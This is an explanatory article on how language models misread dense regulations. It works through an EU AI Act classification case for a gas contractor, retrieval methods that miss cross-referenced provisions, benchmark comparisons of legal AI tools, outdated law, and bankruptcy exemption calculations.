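# Using language models to interpret dense regulations, and the risk of confident misreading

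## What it takes to apply a regulation to a case

A regulation is a set of binding general rules that a legislature or agency issues for a whole field of activity, such as banking, food safety or artificial intelligence. Long regulations are hard to use because the rule for a single case is rarely in one place. It may be spread over six or seven places, one of them in a different law, and each can change the effect of the others. Companies, public agencies, lawyers and private individuals now ask language models (LLMs) about these texts. LLMs are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer by producing text. Their answers are usually fluent and often cite real provisions, but some are wrong. A confident misreading is a wrong statement of what the law requires in a case, given without any sign of doubt. Looking at how a careful person applies a regulation without a machine helps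 show where such an error can enter.

### The parts of a regulation

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a fair example of a dense regulation. It has 113 articles in thirteen chapters, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable. It also has fourteen annexes. Lawyers use the word "provision" for any numbered unit of a law, whether an article, a section or a paragraph.

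The opening provisions set the scope, meaning the people, things and places that the law covers. Definitions come next, and they often give ordinary words a special sense. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*), so a town council can be a provider. The duties follow and depend on a party's role. Article 16 lists the duties of providers, and Article 26 lists those of "deployers", the organisations that use a system under their own authority. Conditions limit when a duty arises, and exceptions remove it, though an exception may have its own exception.

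Cross-references point from one provision to another that defines, limits or extends it. Article 3(62) of the Act, for example, defines "critical infrastructure" only by reference to a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, and a separate Commission regulation under that directive lists the essential services concerned. A reader therefore needs all three legal instruments to understand the term.

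Annexes contain lists and technical detail, and they are as binding as the articles. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add rules where the Act empowers it to. Its delegated acts supplement the law or amend non-essential parts of it, while its implementing acts specify how to carry it out, such as how national authorities run test environments for new AI systems.

Application dates are easy to miss, because a law can be in force for years before a given duty applies. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems were to start two years later. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For the systems listed in Annex III, those duties now start on 2 December 2027.

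Authorities publish official guidance to explain how they read a regulation. Companies follow it closely, but it is not law and does not bind the courts. In the EU, the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means. The main guidance on the AI Act's high-risk category, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is still a draft, dated May 2026. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

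### From the text to a conclusion

Applying such a law to one case takes roughly eight steps, though experienced lawyers combine several. The first is to find the provisions that bear on the case. The second is to assemble them by writing out the rule as it stands on the relevant date, with the definitions, exceptions and amendments worked into it.

Then the reader has to settle what the words mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one set of commitments for makers of general-purpose AI, uses the three common methods: the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the term or statute. These methods can lead to different readings. For example, a narrow reading of a word may fit the sentence but defeat the rule's purpose.

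Establishing the facts is a separate task that tests of AI tend to skip. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an answer key) present the facts after a lawyer has picked out the relevant ones and put them in order. People without a lawyer give much messier accounts. Lou and Shin cite a survey of American federal judges and court clerks in which a recurring complaint was that self-represented parties omit material information or bury it in a long narrative.

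The fifth step is classification: deciding whether the facts fall under the legal term. For example, deciding whether a device that measures pressure in a pipe is a "safety component" requires a legal conclusion. The reader then checks each condition and exception. Some cases also need a calculation. Breach of a provider's duties under the AI Act carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus changed this to whichever is lower for "small mid-caps", the size class just above small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €15 million or €3 million, depending on its size class.

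The last step is to state the conclusion, how certain it is, and any assumptions it rests on. An error at any earlier step usually carries through to the conclusion. If a reader gets each of the eight steps right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight will be right only about 66% of the time. Independence is a simplification, since a hard case tends to be hard at several steps.

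### A gas contractor under the AI Act

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act. One question they rated hard concerns a private contractor that operates a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system from a vendor, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on local data, and puts it into service under its own brand. The assistants had to identify which provisions decide how the Act classifies the system and the contractor, and whether the contractor must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (a study of how the system could affect people's rights) before using it.

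The answer key lists Article 6(2), Annex III point 2, Article 25(1), Articles 16 and 26, and Article 27(1). It follows the law as of 1 May 2026, but the explanation below uses the text as amended in July.

Article 6(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, classifies every system that Annex III refers to as high-risk. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The contractor supplies gas, so the sector fits. The question contains no information on whether the system is a safety component, because Virgolin and colleagues describe who licensed, tuned and branded the system but not what it does.

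An AI component might close a valve when pressure rises, or it might sort customers' emails. Under the amended definition in Article 3(14) of the EU AI Act, a component is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Digital Omnibus also inserted paragraphs 1a and 1b into Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems that serve solely non-safety aspects such as convenience or performance optimisation, and paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under these provisions, the valve controller counts as a safety component and the email sorter does not.

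A tool that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance is much harder to classify. The European Commission's draft guidelines use almost exactly this example, for gas pipelines, and put the tool outside the high-risk category because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. Yet the same draft counts detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if failing to do that maintenance may directly put the infrastructure and people at risk. The two passages can probably be reconciled by taking the backup systems into account, as the draft instructs. A contractor with weaker backups could therefore get the opposite answer for the same software. The draft also predates the July definition.

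A second missing fact is whether an EU member state has identified the operator as a "critical entity" under the 2022 directive. The Commission reads point 2 as applying only if this has happened. The wording of point 2 contains no such limit. The Commission derives it from the cross-reference in Article 3(62), and a court could disagree.

Even if the system falls under point 2, Article 6(3) may exempt it. The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. The exemption is unlikely to help with a true safety component. The draft guidelines rule it out for a fire alarm controller in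 a data centre because the controller helps prevent direct damage and harm, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a gas shut-off system. A provider who relies on Article 6(3) must document the assessment and register the system.

The contractor may count as the system's provider, even though it bought the system from a vendor and so seems to be only a deployer. Under Article 25(1), as reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a third party takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk. The same applies to someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The contractor's branding meets the first condition if the vendor's product was already high-risk, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently. Fine-tuning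 alone may or may not be a substantial modification, depending largely on whether the vendor foresaw the change in its original conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it reaches the market. All three conditions require the system to be high-risk in the end, so the missing fact about its function matters here too.

If the contractor is the provider, it has the duties in Article 16, including technical documentation, a quality management system and the conformity assessment. It also operates the system, so it remains a deployer with the duties in Article 26, such as following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs. The systems in the test often missed that one company holds both roles. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor must still hand over documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it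 had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

The remaining duty to check is the impact assessment. Article 27(1) requires one from public bodies and from private entities that provide public services, which seems to include the contractor. The same sentence exempts high-risk systems in the area of Annex III point 2, so the contractor has no such duty for a safety component in the gas supply. Both the rule and the exception appear in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an unofficial plain-text copy of the original Act. The July amendment changed paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 27 but not this exception.

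The answer key is right about point 2 uses, but that does not mean gas contractors never need an impact assessment. If the licensed system scored the creditworthiness of household customers, it would fall under point 5(b) of Annex III, which the exception does not cover, and Article 27(1) would apply in full.

A sound answer is therefore conditional. If the system is a safety component and, on the Commission's reading, the contractor is a designated critical entity, the system is high-risk. The contractor is then very probably its provider as well as its deployer, and does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duties start on 2 December 2027. If the system does something else, the person answering has to find out what it does and check Annex III again.

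### How a language model answers, and how the answer can fail

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, selecting each according to probabilities it computes from the question and everything written so far. Recent models first write out long intermediate reasoning in the same way. When a user asks about a law without supplying it, the model relies on its training, which adjusted its internal numbers until it predicted text well but did not store the statute as a file it can open. Its recall of a famous provision may be excellent, but it can blend the 2024 text with later versions and with commentators' summaries, which leave things out. For example, a scholarly note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the impact assessment as a duty whenever public authorities use high-risk systems, omitting the exception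 for point 2. If the user, or software that searches a collection for relevant passages (retrieval), supplies the current wording, the model can work from that text and quote it. It can still misapply the text or fill a gap from memory without marking where the supplied text ends.

In the gas case, "The contractor provides a public service, so Article 27(1) obliges it to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment" is a confident misreading if the system is a safety component. The article exists and does concern private providers of public services, but the conclusion is false. Anyone who checks the citation but stops halfway through the relevant sentence will think the answer is correct.

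An answer that lists the Article 16 duties correctly but omits Article 26 is incomplete, though each statement in it is true. It becomes a misreading if it presents the list as everything the contractor has to do, and readers tend to take a tidy list as complete even if the model doesn't describe it that way.

Citing a source that does not exist, such as an "Article 27(6)" when Article 27 has five paragraphs, is a different fault. It is one kind of hallucination, the usual word for content that a model states as fact although it is false or its source does not support it. An invented citation is embarrassing in a court filing, but anyone who looks for the paragraph will find that it is not there.

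An assistant that answers "That depends on whether the system is a safety component" is right to hedge, because the facts it has leave that open. Hedging on whether Annex III mentions gas would be a mistake, since the text settles the question.

The most worrying answer in this case is a flat "the system is high-risk". It might turn out to be true, but the law does not support it on the stated facts, and the model has in effect supplied the missing fact. This is common. Lou and Shin cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which language models, given prompts that lacked necessary information, assumed a value without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time.

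### Degrees of reliance

How much harm a misreading does depends on how people use the output. At the lowest degree of reliance, the model is a search aid. It returns the six provisions for the gas case, and the contractor's lawyer reads and applies them. The main danger is that the list omits a provision. At the next degree, the model writes a draft, such as a memo that applies the provisions to the contractor, and the lawyer checks every step against the Act before anyone uses it. At the third, the model makes a recommendation, such as "treat this system as not high-risk", and a manager accepts or rejects it, usually without checking the provisions. At the fourth, the model makes a decision that takes effect without anyone approving it, as when compliance software files the system as not high-risk and releases it for use.

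The European Commission draws a similar line in its draft guidelines, but only to decide which tools in sensitive areas count as merely preparatory under Article 6(3). A tool that gives an official relevant legal provisions and existing internal guidelines can qualify, because it does not evaluate the case at hand. A tool that produces a specific recommendation cannot, even if an official makes the final decision, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. By that logic, many drafts are recommendations, because a memo with the conclusion "not high-risk" already contains an evaluation of the case and remains a draft only through the lawyer's work in checking it.

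## Getting the right legal text in front of the model

Someone asking a model about the gas contractor could paste in Article 27(1) of the AI Act if they already knew it mattered, but most people don't, so software has to find the relevant provisions for them. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches for relevant text and gives the results to the model. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) asked several models from 2024 yes/no questions about American unemployment law. Average accuracy rose from 54% without retrieval to 66% with it, so about a third of the answers were still wrong on questions where random guessing would get half right.

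### How retrieval works

Hariri and Ho's system is fairly typical. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the law into pieces and indexes them. Theirs split each section separately into pieces of up to 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), with neighbouring pieces overlapping by 200 tokens. A keyword index records which words occur in which piece. A meaning-based index needs a separate model to turn each piece into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.

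The program compares each question with the indexed pieces, ranks the pieces by how well they match, and keeps the best few. Hariri and Ho kept five and put the full section each piece came from, with its title and link, into the prompt, which is the text given to the model. If the deciding provision ranked below the top five, it was left out of the prompt.

Keyword search is good at finding exact terms such as rule numbers and defined expressions, but it misses passages that express the same idea in other words. Meaning-based search handles paraphrase better but is weaker on exact terms. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) tested both on the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre, in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Keyword search put 68% of the relevant passages in its top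 ten results, and a strong general-purpose embedding model put 76% there. Combining keyword search with an embedding model trained on similar rulebooks reached 77%, so the general-purpose model provided most of the gain without special training. Deußer and colleagues also point out that clauses in different chapters often have nearly the same wording but a different scope or different exemptions. A program that ranks by resemblance has little basis for choosing between them.

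### Why the deciding passage goes missing

Search favours passages that resemble the question, but the passage that decides the case in a regulation may not resemble it at all. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire-safety law. A member of the public asked the National Fire Agency whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is a "windowless floor", a status that triggers requirements for equipment such as sprinklers. The decree that defines "windowless floor" shares many words with the question, so a search finds it easily. But that decree takes its measure of floor area from Article 119 of a different decree, made under the Building Act, which measures between the centrelines of walls and columns. The question can't be answered without Article 119, which shares little of its wording.

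The gas case is similar. A search for "fundamental rights impact assessment" should find Article 27, but it is much less likely to find Article 3(62), the definition that leads to the directive on critical entities, because that definition mentions neither gas nor impact assessments. *LexPath* (2026) describes another case, from Chinese food law. Several articles of the Food Safety Law depend on whether there are "serious circumstances", and Article 67 of the implementing regulations defines that phrase with thresholds such as goods worth more than 20,000 yuan. A keyword search missed Article 67.

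Splitting the text into pieces also causes problems. *StrucChunk* (2026) reports that a 512-token limit split section 167 of India's Code of Criminal Procedure between its first and second subsections. In the Indian Code of Civil Procedure, "Rule 1" occurs under 51 Orders, so a piece labelled only "Rule 1" could belong to any of them. Searches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tend to confuse its articles with its recitals, the explanatory preamble, which does not itself impose duties. Larger pieces solve only some of these problems because, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues, even a whole article is still separated from definitions and exceptions in other articles.

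These failures may not be visible in the answer. When Deußer and colleagues gave a model no passages, it cited nothing and misstated obligations, yet scored almost as well as the full system on their automatic measure of answer quality. Chae and colleagues found that models adapted to the fire-safety field were more likely to invent an answer when a key provision was missing, which is a concern for anyone planning to buy a specialised model because they expect it to be safer.

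### Ways to supply the missing text

The simplest remedy is to drop the search and give the model the whole law. This is probably the best default for a question that stays within one or two acts, since no search ranking can then leave out a provision. It doesn't work for a large body of law, such as Hariri and Ho's collection of American state statutes, which runs to 488 million words, far more than any model can read at once. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) also lists known weaknesses of long inputs: models can overlook material in the middle, their output may get worse as the input grows, and processing irrelevant text is expensive. The studies it cites for the loss of quality date from 2024, and newer models probably lose less. Even a model that read the complete AI Act perfectly would lack the 2022 directive that determines which gas operators are critical entities.

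Another remedy is to follow the cross-references. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces a test for this, RegOps-Bench, with 231 questions about South Korea's rules for publicly funded research. Those rules are spread over twelve documents, from a statute down to a practitioner's manual. For each question, the answer key lists every article that governs the case, 3.65 on average. Fixed rules complete the list; for example, the list for a question about a sanction must also include the provisions on settlement and disqualification.

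Their method, RefWalk, first reduces the question to its topic and conditions, such as who is acting and when. It runs an ordinary meaning-based search for 50 candidates and adds articles linked to the best of them by citation or delegation. Then it scores all the articles against three versions of the question (the original wording, the topic and conditions alone, and both together) and ranks each article by its best score. It penalizes articles from the manual so that binding law tends to rank higher. The model receives the top ten articles.

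RefWalk's top ten results included every governing article for 45.9% of the questions, against 38.5% for ordinary meaning-based search. Its rate was 89.6% on the simplest questions but only 10.5% on the hardest, where the answer is conditional and usually draws on several documents. The model would therefore have worked from an incomplete set of rules on about nine in ten of the hardest questions. One likely reason is that RefWalk follows citations only one step, while the reference chains in the two hardest groups average about three steps and a lawyer would follow them until no relevant reference was left open.

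Those figures may be slightly too harsh. A language model wrote 175 of the questions. Four practitioners reviewed a sample, and for about a quarter of the machine-written questions, at least two of them agreed that the answer key included an unnecessary article. Ju and Lee compared RefWalk only with other search methods. It would be useful to compare it with giving a model all twelve documents at once, since they total about 478,000 tokens, which some models can now take in. On questions about American health-privacy rules, which have a much flatter structure, plain meaning-based search already found 90% of what was needed, so the value of following references depends heavily on the regulation. The gain was modest in the Korean fire-safety test, where the share of relevant provisions found in the top ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model and from 53.8% to 54.7% with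 a stronger one.

Following references also requires a complete list of them. The automatic extraction described in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) found 84% of the cross-references in the GDPR and 87% of those in the AI Act, missing 36 and 44. It tended to miss those with unusual phrasing, such as a bare mention of "paragraphs 1 and 2" with no article number. Occasionally the legislature itself gets a reference wrong. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) cites *Chickasaw Nation v. United States*, a 2001 Supreme Court case about a gaming statute that described tax provisions on reporting and withholding but cited the chapter on wagering taxes. Some references also run in only one direction. The Chinese definition of "serious circumstances" names the articles of the Food Safety Law it applies to, so a program that starts from the law has to look for provisions that refer back to it.

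Another approach is to attach the missing context to each passage before anyone searches. Jalocha and Michelsen give the example of a rule that the police's costs are reimbursable "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Only paragraph 4(1) reveals that these are cases in which an officer fails to complete training through their own fault. The researchers had a language model write a short note of context for each passage, then searched the passages with the notes attached. The right passage reached the top ten for at most 55% of the questions on Danish rules and 59% on Polish rules, though they had kept only questions that an ordinary search could not solve. Most of the remaining failures came from poor notes, which suggests that better models would help.

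STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant from Stanford University's RegLab, takes this approach further. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system splits a legal code into its numbered units and attaches to each one the headings above it, the relevant definitions and cross-references, and any editorial notes. A language model then decides whether each unit meets the user's criteria, and the system compiles the results. The model reads every unit, not just the top few search results, except any that an optional keyword filter has already removed to save money. San Francisco used STARA to list the city's advisory bodies and commissions, and it found all 111 that officials knew of and 33 more.

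The last remedy is an agent, a model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and can decide to search again. This is closest to how a lawyer works, but the evidence for it on statutes is thin. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German law with and without web search. On 115 questions about rules amended after the models' training, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases from memory and 47% with web search. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 24% to 63%. Both models reached 83% to 87% when a program instead supplied provisions in force when the events happened, drawn from a database of dated versions. Stronger agents searching an official legal database might well do better than these two did on the open web, but this test doesn't show that.

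### Unemployment law in fifty states

The most informative comparison of finished products concerns unemployment insurance, which every American state regulates in its own statute within a federal framework. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months each year comparing these laws in a 200-page report. Hariri and Ho turned the report into a benchmark, LaborBench, with the lawyers' findings as the answer key. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes/no questions from LaborBench to test STARA and the multi-state survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large commercial legal databases.

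Accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, doesn't show which kind of error a system makes, so the study also reports precision, the share of yes answers that were right, and recall, the share of existing laws that the system found. Westlaw AI had 50% precision and 91% recall. A system would get those scores if eleven states had a certain law and it answered yes for twenty states, including ten of the eleven.

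| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best ordinary retrieval system from the earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, with 596 false alarms. Lexis+ AI was usually right when it answered yes but missed about seven in ten laws. Both were less accurate than ordinary retrieval with 2024 models. Westlaw AI may even have been less accurate than always answering no. The paper's row for always answering yes implies that half the correct answers were yes, but its error counts imply only about 40%. If the 40% figure is right, always answering no would have been about 60% accurate, slightly better than Westlaw AI and slightly worse than Lexis+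 AI.

One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alabama may, under section 25-11-14 of its code, but Alaska has no such power. STARA got both right. Lexis+ AI listed neither state, so it was wrong about Alabama. Westlaw AI listed both, so it was wrong about Alaska. The four Alaska provisions it cited are real and cover related subjects (child-support deductions, arrangements with other states, the recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits, and collection within the food-stamp programme), but none of them authorises the deduction.

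In these errors, the search found relevant text but the system misread it. Westlaw AI treated "extended" base periods, which help people injured at work, as "alternative" base periods, which help anyone whose recent wages don't fit the standard calculation. STARA misread a Michigan provision on sharing information with the federal agriculture department as a power to deduct money. Better search will not prevent these errors. Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand. The right section was among the five supplied in 93% of them, but the answer was correct in only 77% of those cases.

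STARA's 69 misses look more like failures of retrieval. Two questions accounted for 24 of them, probably because the keyword filter dropped provisions with unusual wording before the model could read them. Others arose because STARA searched only statutes, while some states, including Utah, Oregon and Nevada, settle the question in regulations or policy documents.

How a person asks the question matters too. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the definitions they gave the other systems. This put the tool at a disadvantage, though its customers face the same limit. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. STARA was much slower than either, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question across fifty states, or 50 minutes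 with four tasks running at once.

Afane and colleagues checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false alarms against the statutes and found that 135 were real provisions that the government's lawyers had left out of the answer key. Of the rest, 44 were errors of reasoning and two cited the wrong state. For California, the Department's report listed only financial hardship as a ground for waiving repayment of overpaid benefits, although the statute also covers cases where recovery would be unfair or where the employer induced the overpayment. Michigan had nine omissions in 31 questions. The researchers suggest that the omissions arose because states use different terms for the same idea and some rules sit in definitions or cross-references. Both also cause errors in software.

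Correcting these omissions produces the 92% in the last row, which is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores because the researchers fully rechecked only STARA's apparent errors. For Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, they checked the false alarms on three sample questions and found that 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were in fact correct. A full correction would also have revealed new errors. Lexis+ AI had only 97 apparent false alarms, so it must have wrongly answered no to at least 38 of the 135 laws that the Department missed. Nobody rechecked the cases where STARA and the Department both answered no, so laws that both overlooked still count as correct answers. Some of the researchers also helped to develop STARA. The ranking of the three systems seems safe, but 92% is better treated as a favourable estimate.

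### The wrong date and the wrong place

A provision can be genuine, relevant and complete but still be the wrong law because it was not in force when the events in question happened. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version in force at that time generally governs, although newer rules sometimes apply to earlier events, for instance to fill a gap or better protect people's rights.

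Prior and colleagues wrote their German questions around changes in the law. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection needed a handwritten signature until 1 January 2025, when email became enough, so a model relying on the old text would wrongly decide for the landlord. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The law has allowed this only since August 2017, so the order was unlawful. Web search did noticeably worse on older facts than on recent ones, probably because search engines favour current pages. The program with the database of dated legal texts read the date from the question and discarded every version not in force then. After that, it made no significant difference whether it searched by embedding or let the model choose sections from a table of contents.

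The AI Act now poses this problem. The July 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk duties and added bans, including one on "nudification" apps that began to apply on 2 December 2026. If a company asked about its current obligations today, a model working from the 2024 text would include high-risk duties that have not yet begun and omit the new ban, while quoting an official publication accurately.

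Case law goes out of date in the same way. In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 model and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, with the lowest in administrative law. The professors attributed this to *Chevron*, the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, after the model's training data ended. *Chevron* had been central to the subject for forty years, so nearly everything the model had learned about it was obsolete. A year later, GPT-5.5 got mostly A-range grades and one B+, which the professors did not consider a clear improvement overall. They caution that the sample is small.

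A current text can also contain old law. Michigan's code still includes a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method. An outdated text can stay prominent because it is popular. South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, but Chae and colleagues note that commercial search engines often still rank the old one highest. It is also unsafe to let a model work out the current text from the amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Prior and others in which models merged amendments into statutes. The result matched the true text exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

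Mistakes about jurisdiction are harder to spot when jurisdictions copy one another's laws. Colorado and the federal government define "employer" in almost the same words, and both use a threshold of 20 days that fall in 20 different weeks. One model in Hariri and Ho's tests read this as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for the federal law, which made the matching rules appear to differ. Training a model on one jurisdiction's law also does not prepare it for another's. Deußer and colleagues adapted models to Abu Dhabi's rulebooks, but this did not improve the models' performance on Australian legal questions.

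### A checklist for assembling the text

Software can do some of these steps and others need a person, but someone has to be responsible for each one before the model starts on the case.

- Write down the jurisdiction and the date of the facts. If the question is about future conduct, use the date on which the conduct will happen.
- Get the consolidated text in force on that date from an official source where one exists, then check separately for later amendments and for the dates on which individual duties start. Do not ask the model to merge amendments.
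- Supply the whole act if the model can take it. Otherwise supply complete articles or sections with the headings above them.
- Add the provisions on scope, the definitions of every term the answer depends on, the annexes, and the exceptions.
- Follow each cross-reference that could affect the answer, including vague ones such as "the preceding paragraph" and those that lead into other laws, until none is left open.
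- Search in the other direction for provisions that refer back to the ones already found, especially in implementing regulations and delegated acts.
- Include regulations and official guidance, labelled by type, so that the model can tell binding rules from advice. Label recitals and expired provisions too.
- Search by exact term and by meaning, with more than one wording. For a survey, ask about a few jurisdictions at a time.
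- Keep a list of what the model received and what the search failed to find. An empty search result is weak evidence that no rule exists.

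## Having the model apply the rule to the facts

A model given the complete, current text still has to apply the rule to the facts of the case. In Hariri and Ho's tests, models sometimes failed to do this even with the right section supplied. Bankruptcy and tax are good fields for studying such errors because their rules are long and the answers are numbers that a program can check.

### A bankruptcy case with one cross-reference

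A person who files for bankruptcy in the United States (the debtor) can keep certain property from creditors. Section 522(d) of the federal Bankruptcy Code lists these exemptions, most of which have a dollar limit. For example, an unmarried debtor who may use the federal list files in December 2026. She has $20,000 of equity in her home (its value minus the mortgage), a car worth $9,000, and $12,000 in savings.

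The dollar amounts are easy to get wrong. An official edition of the U.S. Code prints $15,000 for a home, $2,400 for a car, and $800 plus up to $7,500 for a general-purpose exemption that covers any property. A footnote to each figure points to later inflation adjustments, which are made every three years. *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025), a notice from the Judicial Conference of the United States, lists the current amounts for cases filed from 1 April 2025 as $31,575 for the home, $5,025 for one car, and $1,675 plus up to $15,800 for the general-purpose exemption.

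The $15,800 is only a ceiling. Paragraph (5) lets the debtor draw on "any unused amount of the exemption provided under paragraph (1)", which is the exemption for the home. She uses $20,000 of the $31,575 on her home, leaving $11,575. That is below the ceiling, so she can add all of it to the $1,675, for a general-purpose exemption of $13,250. The car exemption protects $5,025 of the car's value, and the general-purpose exemption protects the other $3,975. That leaves $9,275 of the general-purpose exemption for the savings account, so creditors can reach the remaining $2,725 in the account.

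| How the model reads the rule | General-purpose exemption | Property creditors can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | $13,250 | $2,725 |
| Misses the cross-reference to paragraph (1) | $1,675 | $14,300 |
| Adds the full $15,800 whatever the home uses | $17,475 | $0 |
| Uses the amounts printed in the Code | $800 | $22,800 |

All three wrong answers could include real citations to paragraphs (1), (2) and (5). The $0 answer is probably the most dangerous, because the debtor might file believing she would lose nothing.

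A small change in the facts can also change the result. A renter with no home to protect can apply the full $17,475 to other property. According to the legislative notes that CustomsMobile reprints, Congress designed paragraph (5) this way to avoid discriminating against people who don't own a home. The consumer-law publisher NCLC notes that the amounts double for a married couple filing jointly, so a couple who owned the same property together would lose none of it.

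The example also assumed that the debtor may use the federal list, which is a separate legal question. Under section 522(b), a debtor can normally choose between the federal list and state law, but a state can rule out the federal list. A model can do the arithmetic correctly but apply the wrong state's law. The right state is the one where the debtor lived for the 730 days before filing. If she moved between states in that time, it is the one where she lived for most of the 180 days before those 730 days. If this residence rule would leave her with no exemptions at all, she may use the federal list even if the state has ruled it out.

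### Longer cases and distracting statements

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates test cases on bankruptcy exemptions. Legal experts encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states as structured data, and labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that could cover them. For each case, the program picks a debtor, some possessions and a history of addresses, and writes them up as a short story. It then searches the lawful ways of assigning exemptions for one that protects the most value. In one case, a man moved from Pennsylvania to Arizona in February 2024 and filed for bankruptcy that July. The right answer is that he can choose between the federal and Pennsylvania exemptions, although he lives in Arizona.

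The benchmark has 9,765 tasks, and the researchers tested 13 models on it. The tasks follow the steps a lawyer would take, in order: identify the available lists of exemptions, decide which exemptions cover each item, calculate how much each protects, total the property left unprotected, and choose the best full plan of claims. Because a program generates the cases, the researchers could change one source of difficulty, such as the number of possessions, and hold the rest constant. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

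| Task and condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available lists, one address | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Available lists, three addresses | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Available lists, four addresses | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Available lists, five addresses | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Best plan, two possessions | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
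| Best plan, eight possessions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Best plan, no distracting statements | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Best plan, irrelevant facts added | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Best plan, opinions added | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Best plan, both added | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

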